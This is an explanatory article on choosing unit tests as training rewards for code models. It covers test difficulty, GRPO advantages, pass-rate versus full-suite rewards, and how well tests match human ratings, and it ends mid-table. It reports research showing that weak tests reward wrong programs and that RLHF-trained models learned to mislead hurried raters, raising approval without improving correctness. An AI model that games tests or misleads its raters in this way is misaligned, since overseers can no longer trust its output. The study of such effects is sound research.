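# Choosing unit tests as a training reward for code: simple tests, hard tests and agreement with human judgement

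## How unit tests stand in for human judgement in training

A unit test runs a program on a given input and checks the output. Programmers write unit tests to catch mistakes in their own code. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also use them for training. The model writes a program, a computer runs the tests on it, and the model receives a reward if the program passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call this a standard way to improve the code that language models write.

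Unit tests let developers score a program without anyone reading it, so they can repeat the process hundreds of thousands of times during training. But someone has to choose the tests, and a wrong program can pass a few easy ones. That choice largely determines which programs the model learns to write.

### A small problem and two tests

HumanEval, a popular set of 164 short Python exercises, includes one that asks for the elements two lists have in common, without repeats and in ascending order. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT's answer passed the exercise's tests but was still wrong. The function below has the same fault.

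```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line finds the shared elements and sorts them, which is all the task requires. The last line then undoes the sorting by turning the list back into a set, a Python structure that keeps no order. This fault is often hidden because the standard Python interpreter happens to list sets such as {2, 3} in ascending order. On an easy test with the inputs [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the function correctly returns [2, 3]. An edge-case test is one whose input triggers a fault that most inputs leave hidden. For example, with the inputs [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

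HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per exercise on average. Liu and colleagues generated more tests, which raised the average to 764. The [6, 8, 1] input comes from the larger set.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by trial and reward. The policy picks each piece of text partly at random, so it can write many different programs for the same problem.

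1. The policy writes a group of programs for one problem. Li and colleagues used groups of 16.
2. A computer runs each program on the problem's tests and records every pass and fail.
3. A scoring rule turns those results into one number per program, the reward. The usual rule gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other; a common alternative gives the fraction of tests passed.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the better-scoring programs more likely next time and the worse-scoring ones less likely.

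"Better" in the last step means better than the rest of the group, at least in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), one of the two algorithms that Li and colleagues tested. GRPO converts each reward *r* into an advantage,

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a program more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

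Suppose the policy writes 16 programs for the shared-elements problem. Four are correct, eight contain the set fault and four crash. If the reward depends only on the easy test, twelve programs score 1 and the mean is 0.75. Each of the twelve, including the faulty ones, gets an advantage of about +0.58, and each crashing program gets −1.73. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to write the faulty function. If programs must also pass the edge-case test, only the four correct ones score 1. Each gets an advantage of +1.73, while each program with the set fault gets −0.58, so the update now makes the policy less likely to write the faulty function.

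Zhang (2026) stresses in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, so the errors do not average out with repetition as random scoring mistakes can. MBPP, the benchmark in that study, has about three tests per task, compared with about 105 in an extended version.

A harder test helps only if the policy can sometimes pass it. If all 16 programs fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all 16 pass.

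### Correctness, human rating and training reward

Passing tests is a means to an end, and the end is a program that a competent person would judge to be right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give a useful vocabulary for the distance between the two. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates ratings that people have given. They separate three scores:

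| Score | Symbol | Who or what produces it | Its place in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | R* | Experts without a time limit, often several per item | What the developer wants |
| Human rating | R-human | Individual people with limited time | What the developer can collect |
| Training reward | R-train | An automatic procedure | What the developer can afford to compute at every step |

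Unit tests stand in for human ratings during training because people are too slow to rate every program. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs produced 786,432 programs, from 768 updates with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem. At ten minutes per program, rating them all by hand would take about 131,000 hours. Wen and colleagues' entire human study, which covered question-answering as well as programming, took 150 hours.

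The human rating is in turn an imperfect proxy for correctness, used because careful experts cost too much to consult on a large scale. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people under cognitive load take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve answers just for being assertive or long. A reward that imitates such ratings reproduces their errors, and training exploits those errors repeatedly. The policy can then raise its reward, and perhaps its human rating too, without writing more correct programs.

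Wen and colleagues took their programming problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests each. They didn't have many human ratings of programs to build a reward from, so they watched how their raters worked. The raters typically wrote a couple of simple tests per program, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate this, the researchers gave a reward of 1 to a program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, defined as the two that the most programs sampled from the initial model could pass.

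They report that this reward matched their raters' judgements somewhat better than the full test suite did, and that training on it raised human approval but barely improved correctness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that their training code truncated roughly 30% of the programming problems, so the model did not see them in full. They would nevertheless be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

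By definition R* comes from experts with no time limit, but Wen and colleagues set it from test results, without having experts read the programs. They counted a program as correct if it passed all of its APPS tests. People without a time limit had designed those tests, so experts contributed only indirectly. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the paper on an early system for programming contests, names APPS among the datasets whose tests let many wrong programs through. Even the official tests of contest sites have gaps. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues had an AI agent write new tests for problems from AtCoder, a contest site, and confirmed that 589 of 20,375 programs the site had accepted were wrong. That is about 3%, small enough for the full suite to remain a far better guide to correctness than two easy tests, though passing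 it is still only an estimate of correctness.

### What people judge when they judge a program

"Human judgement" of code can mean several things, and studies that use the phrase often measure different ones.

A timed rating is a person's judgement, made within a few minutes, of whether a program is correct. Wen and colleagues gave ten students of computer science or electronic engineering ten minutes per program. The students could run the code and write their own tests. They rated their confidence that the program was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. The students were experienced Python programmers, and some had taken part in contests, but the time limit is a weakness of this kind of rating.

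Judging whether a program is correct is a much larger job when there is no time limit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they flagged. The reviewers were judging the tasks and their tests rather than a stream of new programs, but the audit gives an idea of how much work a dependable expert judgement takes.

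The maintainer of a software project considers more than correctness when deciding whether code should become part of the project, so a correct program can still be rejected. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers either accept a proposed change or request revisions. Those who requested revisions gave as their main reason that the change did not do its job, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. An expert who checked only correctness would accept a version of the shared-elements function that sorted properly but ran to forty lines of nested loops, while a maintainer would probably send it back.

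Experts working without a time limit and maintainers both supply expert judgement, in the sense of a skilled person's judgement given enough time. But they answer different questions, and unit tests mostly address the narrower one, because they compare outputs and cannot measure readability.

### False positives and false negatives

A test false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept. The function with the set fault is a test false positive if the only test uses the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2]. If we add a test that uses [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1], the tests reject it. Whether a program is a test false positive therefore depends on both the program and the set of tests.

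Speed makes the distinction between correct and incorrect programs slightly less clear. A program that compares every element of one list with every element of the other gives the right answers but is far too slow on lists of a million numbers. The AlphaCode paper uses a separate term, "slow positives", for correct programs that pass the tests but are too slow for the problem's limits.

A test false negative is a correct program that the tests reject. Suppose the exercise had never named the function, and the tests tried to call one named `common`. A correct solution under the name `shared_elements` would fail every test. Something very similar happened in SWE-bench Verified, where one task asked for an improvement to a Python code-checking tool, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation` that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI notes that many valid solutions failed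 for that reason alone. A benchmark can have both kinds of error at once. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports both overly strict tests and low-coverage tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the team that develops the Qwen language models, states that false positives in training reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalise correct behaviour. It describes unit tests as easy to run at scale but able to cover only "a thin layer of intent", while expert review captures far more of what people want but cannot scale.

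People make the first kind of error too. A human false positive is a wrong program that a human rater accepts. For example, a rater might try the faulty function on two or three short lists, see sorted output each time and mark it correct. Wen and colleagues measured the share of wrong programs that raters approved. They relied on the APPS tests to determine which programs were wrong, so if a bad test had rejected a correct program and a rater had rightly accepted it, this would have been counted as the rater's error.

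### Which tests, and whose judgement

The hurried rater accepts the faulty function, but the expert with no time limit rejects it. No set of tests can produce a reward that matches both judgements.

Wen and colleagues wanted to find out what happens to a model when its reward resembles ordinary human feedback, so a reward with human weaknesses suited their purpose. For a developer who wants working software, however, close agreement with ten-minute human ratings could be a warning sign. The choice of tests therefore depends on whose judgement the reward is meant to match and how closely tests of a given difficulty can match it.

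## From test results to reward: measuring difficulty and combining tests

The usual way to measure a test's difficulty is to sample many programs for the problem, run them on the test and record the share that pass. A lower pass rate means a harder test. In the earlier example, four of the 16 programs are correct, eight have the set fault and four crash. The easy test therefore has a pass rate of 12/16, or 0.75, and the edge-case test has a pass rate of 4/16, or 0.25.

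### Whose programs set the difficulty

A test's measured difficulty depends on which programs the developer samples. Wen and colleagues used only the model they were about to train. Li and colleagues pooled programs from three models of different strength, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They averaged the three pass rates for each test, giving more weight to the models that solve more problems overall, and ranked the tests within each problem by this average. Tests below the 33rd percentile count as hard, tests at or above the 67th count as easy, and the rest are medium. However, if every test of a problem has a pooled pass rate of at least 0.9, all of them count as easy, and if none exceeds 0.1, all of them count as hard.

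Pooling helps distinguish between tests that the starting model never passes. If only that model's programs count, two such tests both have a pass rate of zero, even if a stronger model passes one of them half the time. Percentile cuts have a drawback: they rank a test only against others for the same problem, and most tests are easy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, ran programs from the model Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of contest problems. For 53% of the problems, more than nine tenths of the tests had a pass rate above 0.8. If 92 of a problem's 100 tests are that easy, the hardest third contains 33 tests, including at least 25 that most programs pass.

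Difficulty also shifts during training. If the policy improves until 12 of its 16 programs for the shared-elements problem are correct, the edge-case test's pass rate rises to 0.75, where the easy test started, even though the test hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues observed this drift on a large scale, with tests that began with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 moving steadily towards the easy end. Difficulty labels fixed before training therefore go out of date. Recomputing them takes little extra time, because training already runs the policy's programs on the tests. Wang and colleagues' whole reward calculation, which includes this step, added 0.10 seconds per training iteration.

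Some developers judge difficulty without sampling any programs. The training reward for DeepCoder-14B-Preview, an open coding model, required a program to pass a problem's 15 hardest tests. *Open, Compact Code Generator* explains that the developers judged hardness by input length. Park, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAROT*, had OpenAI models write four sets of tests for each of about 15,000 Python problems, labelled basic, intermediate, complex and edge. Such labels stay fixed, but they may not predict well which programs will fail. Both tests in the shared-elements example have six numbers in their input, so input length would not distinguish them.

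### From many results to one reward

Suppose a problem has K tests, and let s_k be 1 if a program passes test k and 0 if it fails. The full-suite reward, which Li and colleagues call the binary reward, is

R_full = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_K = min(s_1, …, s_K).

The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed:

R_rate = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K.

The difficulty-weighted reward gives each test a weight w_k, larger for harder tests:

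R_weighted = (w_1 s_1 + … + w_K s_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K).

Because the first formula takes the minimum, a program's full-suite reward depends only on its worst result. A program that passes 99 tests and fails one gets 0, the same as a program that crashes on all 100. The share of programs earning the reward therefore cannot exceed the pass rate of the hardest test, and it can be far lower if different programs fail different tests. With 34 tests, the average in APPS, and an independent 95% chance of passing each, about 17% of programs would pass them all. Real results are less independent, since a program that crashes on one input often crashes on the others too.

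The table shows what the reward would be under each rule if the shared-elements problem had eight easy tests and two edge-case tests. In the weighted column, each edge-case test counts four times as much as an easy one.

| Program | Two simplest tests | Full suite | Pass rate | Difficulty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set fault | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Crashes every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

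Difficulty weighting in this form goes back to *MiMo* (2025), the phone maker Xiaomi's report on a reasoning model with seven billion parameters. Xiaomi's researchers were concerned that, with full-suite rewards, a model might never earn anything on hard problems and so never learn from them. They borrowed a solution from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students that awards points for each subtask of a problem. They had several models write programs for every problem, computed each test's pass rate across all the programs, and used these rates to cluster the tests into levels of difficulty.

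They then tried two ways of awarding points for the levels. The soft scheme divides a level's points equally among its tests and adds up the points for the tests passed, which is the difficulty-weighted formula above. The strict scheme awards a level's points only if the program passes every test in that level and in all the easier levels. If the easy and edge-case levels are worth half a point each, the function with the set fault scores 0.5 under both schemes. But a program that passes both edge-case tests and fails one of the eight easy ones scores about 0.94 under the soft scheme and 0 under the strict one. Li and colleagues remark that the MiMo report evaluated this reward only briefly, as one component of a larger training recipe.

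*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) also uses plain pass rates, in training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. It gives the same reason for choosing them: they provide some feedback where a full-suite reward would provide none.

### Why a group has to disagree

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose 16 rewards are all equal. How often that happens depends on the chance p that a single program earns the reward. For rewards of 0 or 1, the probability that a group of 16 contains at least one success and one failure is

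1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16.

| p | Chance of a mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.9997 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 |

The formula is symmetric, so tests that are too easy reduce the training signal just as tests that are too hard do. If 1% of the policy's programs pass the full suite on a hard problem and 60% pass the two simplest tests, rewarding programs for passing just those two tests raises the chance of a mixed group from 0.15 to 0.9997, although many of the rewarded programs will be wrong. On an easier problem, where 60% pass the full suite and 99% pass the simplest tests, the same change lowers the chance from 0.9997 to 0.15. As the policy improves, more problems become like the second one.

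The split within a mixed group matters too. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when k of G programs succeed, GRPO's update for the problem is

g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Here s̄₊ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the successful programs more likely, and s̄₋ is the same for the failures. The multiplier σ is 0.5 for an even split and 0.24 when only one program in 16 succeeds. In the shared-elements example, 12 programs pass the easy test and four pass the edge-case test, so σ is 0.43 for both tests, even though one update makes the set fault more likely and the other makes it less likely.

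The formula for mixed groups applies to one problem at a time, and using it with an average over many problems can give misleading results. If half the problems have p = 0.01 and half have p = 0.99, only 15% of groups will be mixed, but putting the average, 0.5, into the formula gives almost 100%. Bay and Yearick avoided this by using the measured solve rate of each of 215,608 mathematics problems, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. In code training with a full-suite reward, Wang and colleagues typically saw 60% to 70% unanimous groups.

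A unanimous group can still change the model slightly. Many GRPO set-ups penalise drift from a reference model, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this penalty does not vanish when the advantages do. But the penalty contains no information about the tests, and Li and colleagues and the MiMo team both left it out.

The harm from the wasted groups is harder to estimate. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems on which every program fails and the model's relative performance. But a weaker model fails more problems outright, so we would expect a strong correlation even if the wasted groups did no harm.

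One remedy is to sample more programs per task. At p = 0.01, doubling the group from 16 to 32 raises the chance of a mixed group, one with both passes and failures, from 0.15 to about 0.28. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes training a later MiMo model with a 0-or-1 reward and 32 attempts per task. Another remedy is dynamic sampling, which discards unanimous groups and draws new ones until the batch is full. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of programs needed to see both a success and a failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is three at p = 0.5, about ten at p = 0.1 and about a hundred at p = 0.01.

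The MiMo team found that dynamic sampling became less efficient as the policy improved, because more problems reached a perfect pass rate and dropped out of the batch. Deleting those problems from the training data made the updates unstable. The team instead moved them to a separate pool and sampled from it 10% of the time.

A developer can also reward something other than test results. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models on hard problems and found that static checking, which looks for errors without running the program, was a strong alternative to running tests. Partial credit is a smaller change that keeps the tests and the group size but gives different scores to programs that a full-suite reward would score equally.

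### Full-suite reward against partial credit

Li and colleagues tested whether partial credit produces better models. They trained two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one that does not, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training set combined 2,641 problems from LeetCodeDataset, a collection of interview-style exercises, with 880 from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. They tested the models on another 403 problems from the same two sources. Every run lasted 768 updates with identical settings, so each pair of runs differed only in the reward.

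They used both GRPO and RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out), which subtracts the mean reward of the other programs in the group from each program's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests.

| Model and algorithm | Reward | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | Full suite | 40.6 | 57.6 |
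| | Pass rate | 40.9 | 55.6 |
| | Difficulty-weighted | 40.4 | 55.3 |
| | Two-stage | 40.6 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | Full suite | 41.0 | 58.8 |
| | Pass rate | 40.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Full suite | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| | Pass rate | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | Full suite | 22.9 | 30.5 |
| | Pass rate | 22.8 | 28.8 |

The two-stage reward paid for the pass rate during the first 256 updates and for the full suite after that.

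The full-suite and pass-rate rewards give nearly the same pass@1, except on Qwen3-4B, where the full-suite reward is 2.2 points ahead. On pass@16, the pass-rate reward is behind in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Two points is about eight of the 403 problems, so any one of these gaps could be chance, but all four go the same way. Partial credit sped up early learning in the first configuration, but the lead then faded, and it was much weaker under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between partly correct programs when fully correct ones are rare.

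Partial credit also did not help the model solve more problems. In the first configuration, the models trained with the full-suite and pass-rate rewards had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems. Of the rest, the full-suite model alone solved 52 and the pass-rate model alone solved 45.

The result for difficulty weighting is less certain. Li and colleagues call their version a best-effort approximation of MiMo's reward, since Xiaomi has not published the details. As explained above, their percentile cuts may also have given extra weight to many tests that were hardly difficult. They did not tune settings for individual rewards, and they used only self-contained Python exercises.

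### More signal, but not better direction

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that partial credit adds little signal because programs tend to pass or fail all of a problem's tests together. Among the groups with any variation in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in them had a score strictly between 0 and 1.

They then tested whether the extra signal moved the model toward correct solutions. Using an early checkpoint, they selected 392 problems for which none of the 16 sampled programs was fully correct. For each problem, they obtained a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, applied one small GRPO update based on the 16 programs, and measured whether the correct solution had become more likely. A full-suite reward changes nothing here because every program scores 0. The pass-rate reward changed the parameters but left the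 probability of the correct solution almost unchanged. When they added a rewritten correct solution to the group, the probability rose noticeably under either reward.

Updates based on one program at a time showed why. In many groups, some programs pushed the model towards the correct solution and others pushed it away, and the effects largely cancelled out. One problem was to compute a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries of an input grid, modulo 12345. One sampled program multiplied all the entries into a single enormous integer and then divided, passing 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program's approach was easier to turn into a full solution, but a logical error gave it a lower pass rate. The pass-rate reward made the first program more likely and the second less likely.

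To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct solution. Programs that needed only a small repair counted as helpful. Programs that used a different core algorithm, used heuristics to fit the tests or were too slow counted as harmful. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups, and in 116 of those 318 (36.5%) the best-scoring harmful program had a higher pass rate than the best-scoring helpful one. In 225 of all 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

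The first of these figures held up well, staying between 28.8% and 37.4% when the researchers varied the instructions and used GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The second fell as low as 21.5%, so it depends heavily on how strictly the judge defines "harmful". The researchers also tracked the probability of only one correct solution per problem, so they would miss an update that made another correct solution more likely. Still, the probability measurements and the training results both indicate that a program's pass rate can be a poor guide to how much work it still needs.

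### Where partial credit has helped

Wang and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the sheer number of easy tests. Suppose a problem has 90 easy tests and ten hard ones. A change that fixes 30 easy tests raises the pass rate by 0.30, while a change that solves half of the hard ones raises it by 0.05. Modest difficulty weights do not fully correct this, because 90 easy tests can still outweigh ten hard ones that count four times as much. Wang and colleagues therefore also divide each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

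w = exp(−αρ) / (N(ρ) + δ),

where ρ is the test's current pass rate, N(ρ) estimates how many of the problem's tests have a pass rate near ρ, α sets how strongly to favour hard tests, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They combine this partial credit with an ordinary full-suite reward.

They tested the components on problems from the contest site Codeforces, giving the model up to four attempts with feedback in between. The full-suite reward alone reached 31.6% and the plain pass rate 29.4%. Difficulty weights without the correction for numbers reached 35.2%, the corrected weights 37.6%, and the corrected weights plus the full-suite reward 40.4%. When the model had only one attempt, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, the complete method beat the full-suite reward by a much smaller margin, an average of 1.26 points across six benchmarks.

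Partial credit can also compensate for faulty tests. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1.1 to a program that passes every test, −0.1 to one that passes none, and a tenth of the pass rate to any other. When a group contains a program that passes every test, the small differences between the other programs' rewards hardly matter. When it doesn't, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges those differences, so the reward behaves much like a pass rate.

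In training runs on Qwen3-32B, this scheme beat a full-suite reward on LiveCodeBench by 0.6 points with the researchers' own filtered tests, by 0.9 with an existing dataset's tests, and by 1.2 with their own tests without the filter for invalid inputs. Zhang and colleagues inspected tests by hand and found that about 10% were invalid even after filtering. Under a full-suite reward, one such test makes every correct program for a problem a test false negative, so p is zero however good the policy is. With partial credit, a correct program that fails only the invalid test still scores above most of its group.

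Which tests to emphasize may also depend on the strength of the model. Park and colleagues gave their four sets of tests different weights and introduced them in different orders. Among their general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did best when training concentrated on basic tests, while the seven-billion-parameter model did best on several benchmarks when training concentrated on complex tests. Their explanation is that basic tests are too easy to teach a strong model much, and complex tests leave a weak model with almost no reward, which is consistent with the mixed-group formula. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, got worse under most of the schedules but improved substantially when only the basic tests counted.

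The pattern has exceptions. On LiveCodeBench, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model also did best with basic tests alone. Averaging over the four test sets worked better for this model than rewarding only code that passed every test on six of seven benchmarks, including MBPP (66.0% to 63.0%), but worse on LiveCodeBench (12.0% to 14.8%). Park and colleagues' own method scored higher than both, but they reported the best of several schedules, an advantage the two simpler rewards did not have.

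## How well simple tests and full suites matched human raters

All the training results above count a program as good if it passes every test, so they don't show which tests best match people's opinions of a program. Wen and colleagues collected human ratings of programs and compared them with two scores, one from each problem's two simplest tests and one from its full suite.

### How the students rated programs

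The researchers first hired 20 people, mainly students, and had each rate ten programs for practice. They kept ten of these people and dropped the rest for cheating or being very careless. Cheating included handing in answers that read like ChatGPT's. One careless rater ran a program on input in the wrong format and marked it wrong when it failed.

The main study used 250 APPS problems and two programs for each, one from the model before reinforcement learning and one from the model after it. No student saw the same problem twice, and the students didn't know which model had written a program. The researchers disabled copying on the web page so that students couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. Students spent an average of nine of their ten minutes on programs from the model before reinforcement learning.

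In one problem, a shop sells N books about M algorithms. Each book has a price and raises the reader's understanding of each algorithm by a given amount. The program must find the cheapest set of books that brings every algorithm up to level X, or report that no set does. A wrong program might keep buying whichever book offers the best value for money. That works if the shop has only one book, and in many other small cases. But suppose there is one algorithm, X is 10, and the shop has a 6-yen book that adds 9 and an 8-yen book that adds 10. The program buys both for 14 yen, although the 8-yen book alone would be enough.

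To catch this with a test, a student has to think of the right kind of input and work out the correct answer, since the page has no reference solution. Working out the answer is easy for one or two books but very slow for a dozen, which is probably part of why the students preferred simple tests.

The students' pay depended on their stated confidence and on whether their verdict was right, which in practice meant whether it matched the full suite's result. The last column below gives the average pay for a student who is really 60% sure.

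| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5.80 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3.20 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |

Students who leaned even slightly towards one verdict could expect to earn the most by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme was not a proper scoring rule, under which people earn the most by reporting their true confidence. They wanted to discourage students from choosing "unsure", and they warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities. The verdict of correct or incorrect is safer to analyse than the confidence levels.

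### The three correlations

The researchers modelled the simplest-tests reward on how their students tested programs. They later compared it with the students' ratings using Pearson's correlation *r*, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relationship. The right-hand column gives each correlation as a share of identical verdicts. This conversion holds only if the tests and the students each accept exactly half of the programs, so the shares are a rough guide.

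| Comparison | *r* | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One student with another | 0.63 | 81.5% |
| Student with the two simplest tests | 0.59 | 79.5% |
| Student with the full suite | 0.49 | 74.5% |

The simplest tests match the students better, by about five programs in 100 on this reading. Wen and colleagues give p-values below 0.001 for the first two correlations, so those correlations are very unlikely to be zero. Testing whether the difference between 0.59 and 0.49 is more than chance would need a separate calculation.

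The students' pay gave them a strong incentive to agree with the full suite and none to agree with the two simplest tests. If their ratings were still closer to the simplest tests, this is probably because ten minutes wasn't enough time to find the faults that the full suite detects.

The two simple tests agreed with a student almost as well as another student did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, but this small gap understates what the tests miss. Students make some of their errors at random. One happens to try the input that breaks a program while another doesn't, and this lowers the correlation between them. The two tests give the same result every time, so they don't make random errors of this kind. Since their correlation is still slightly lower, they must be missing something that the students have in common.

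The students also read the code, which explains part of what the tests miss. Before testing a program, they often searched it for lines that looked likely to fail on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. A student who spots such a line can reject a program that would pass both of the simplest tests.

### What the comparison leaves open

The simplest-tests reward uses easier tests than the full suite, but also fewer of them, two compared with an average of 34. A wrong program has fewer chances to fail two tests than 34, so two tests picked at random might have agreed with the students just as well. The correlations cannot show whether the agreement comes from the tests' difficulty or their number.

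Wen and colleagues also did not measure how well the hardest tests alone match human ratings. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who went through the study's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, mention no such comparison, and no other study appears to make it. The study by Wen and colleagues is therefore evidence that two simple tests match hurried raters better than all the tests together, but not that simple tests match them better than hard tests do.

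Any program that passes the full suite also passes the two hardest tests, so a reward based on those two would go to every program that earns the full-suite reward, and perhaps to some others. For example, a program might be fast enough for the largest inputs but mishandle an empty list. If few programs pass the two hardest tests but fail the full suite, the two-test reward's correlation with the students' ratings would have to be close to the full suite's 0.49. If many do, it could be higher or lower.

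To settle this, researchers could compare each problem's two simplest tests, two random tests and two hardest tests with the same set of human ratings. With the number of tests fixed at two, only their difficulty would vary. Those who already have ratings would need only a record of which tests each rated program passed.

Another limit is that the researchers checked their rule against ratings by the same group whose habits it imitates. That is a reasonable way to build a stand-in for these ten people, but it doesn't show that the rule would suit others. A professional tester who begins with the largest allowed input might agree more with the full suite. Wen and colleagues list the lack of raters with different skill levels as a limitation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human ratings, so the three correlations still come from one small group's ratings.

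The mix of programs also matters. For 200 of the 250 problems, the researchers picked a balance of cases where the two models' programs were both correct and cases where both were wrong. For the other 50, one program was correct and the other wrong. The sample therefore contained more correct programs than the starting model normally writes, since Chandna, Fluri and Carroll measured that model's accuracy at only 35%. The researchers reweighted the ratings to correct for this when calculating approval and error rates, but they don't mention doing so for the correlations.

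*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the code also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training. If the same limit applied to the programs that the students rated, some would have been cut off before the end. Any person or test can reject an unfinished program, so these programs would raise all three correlations without showing that simple tests and people agree on the difficult cases.

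### When people rate usefulness instead

*Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022) compared unit tests with programmers' ratings of how valuable a piece of generated code was to them. A score of 3 meant the code was at least "somewhat useful".

| | Score of 3 or more | Score below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the unit tests | 75 | 2 |
| Failed the unit tests | 90 | 123 |

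If a score of 3 or more counts as acceptance, these figures give a correlation of 0.49, by coincidence the same as between the students and the full suite. Almost all the disagreement was over code that failed. Programmers valued 42% of that code, and they nearly always valued code that passed.

A student who marks a failing program as correct has usually made a mistake, but a programmer who rates failing code as useful may know that it is wrong and expect to repair it quickly. This explanation fits the results for the study's other measure, edit similarity, which is high when a program's text is close to that of a reference solution. Failing code with low similarity mostly got low scores, while the scores for failing code with high similarity were spread much more evenly.

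When people approve of programs that the full suite rejects, whether they were fooled depends on what they were asked. Nearly correct code is valuable when a coding assistant's user will edit it, and a full-suite reward ignores that value. The same code is a failure for an agent that runs its own code unattended.

People like some qualities of code that do not show up in its output, so a better choice of unit tests could not measure them. *SWE-IF* (2025) scored 31 language models on whether their code worked and whether it followed instructions about other qualities. The two scores together predicted human preference substantially better than either did alone. Both studies treat test results as a single score, so neither shows whether easy or hard tests better match human judgement.

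### One hundred programs and two judges

The ranking of the same two sets of tests can reverse when the judge changes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 20 are correct, 30 are wrong only on edge cases (like the shared-elements function with the set fault), and 50 are plainly wrong.

The simplest tests accept the correct programs and those that are wrong on edge cases, while the full suite accepts only the correct ones. A timed rater accepts 90% of the correct programs, 70% of those that are wrong on edge cases and 10% of the plainly wrong ones. An expert with plenty of time accepts 95%, 10% and 0% of the same groups. The table shows how many programs each of them accepts.

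| Group | Programs | Simplest tests | Full suite | Timed rater | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
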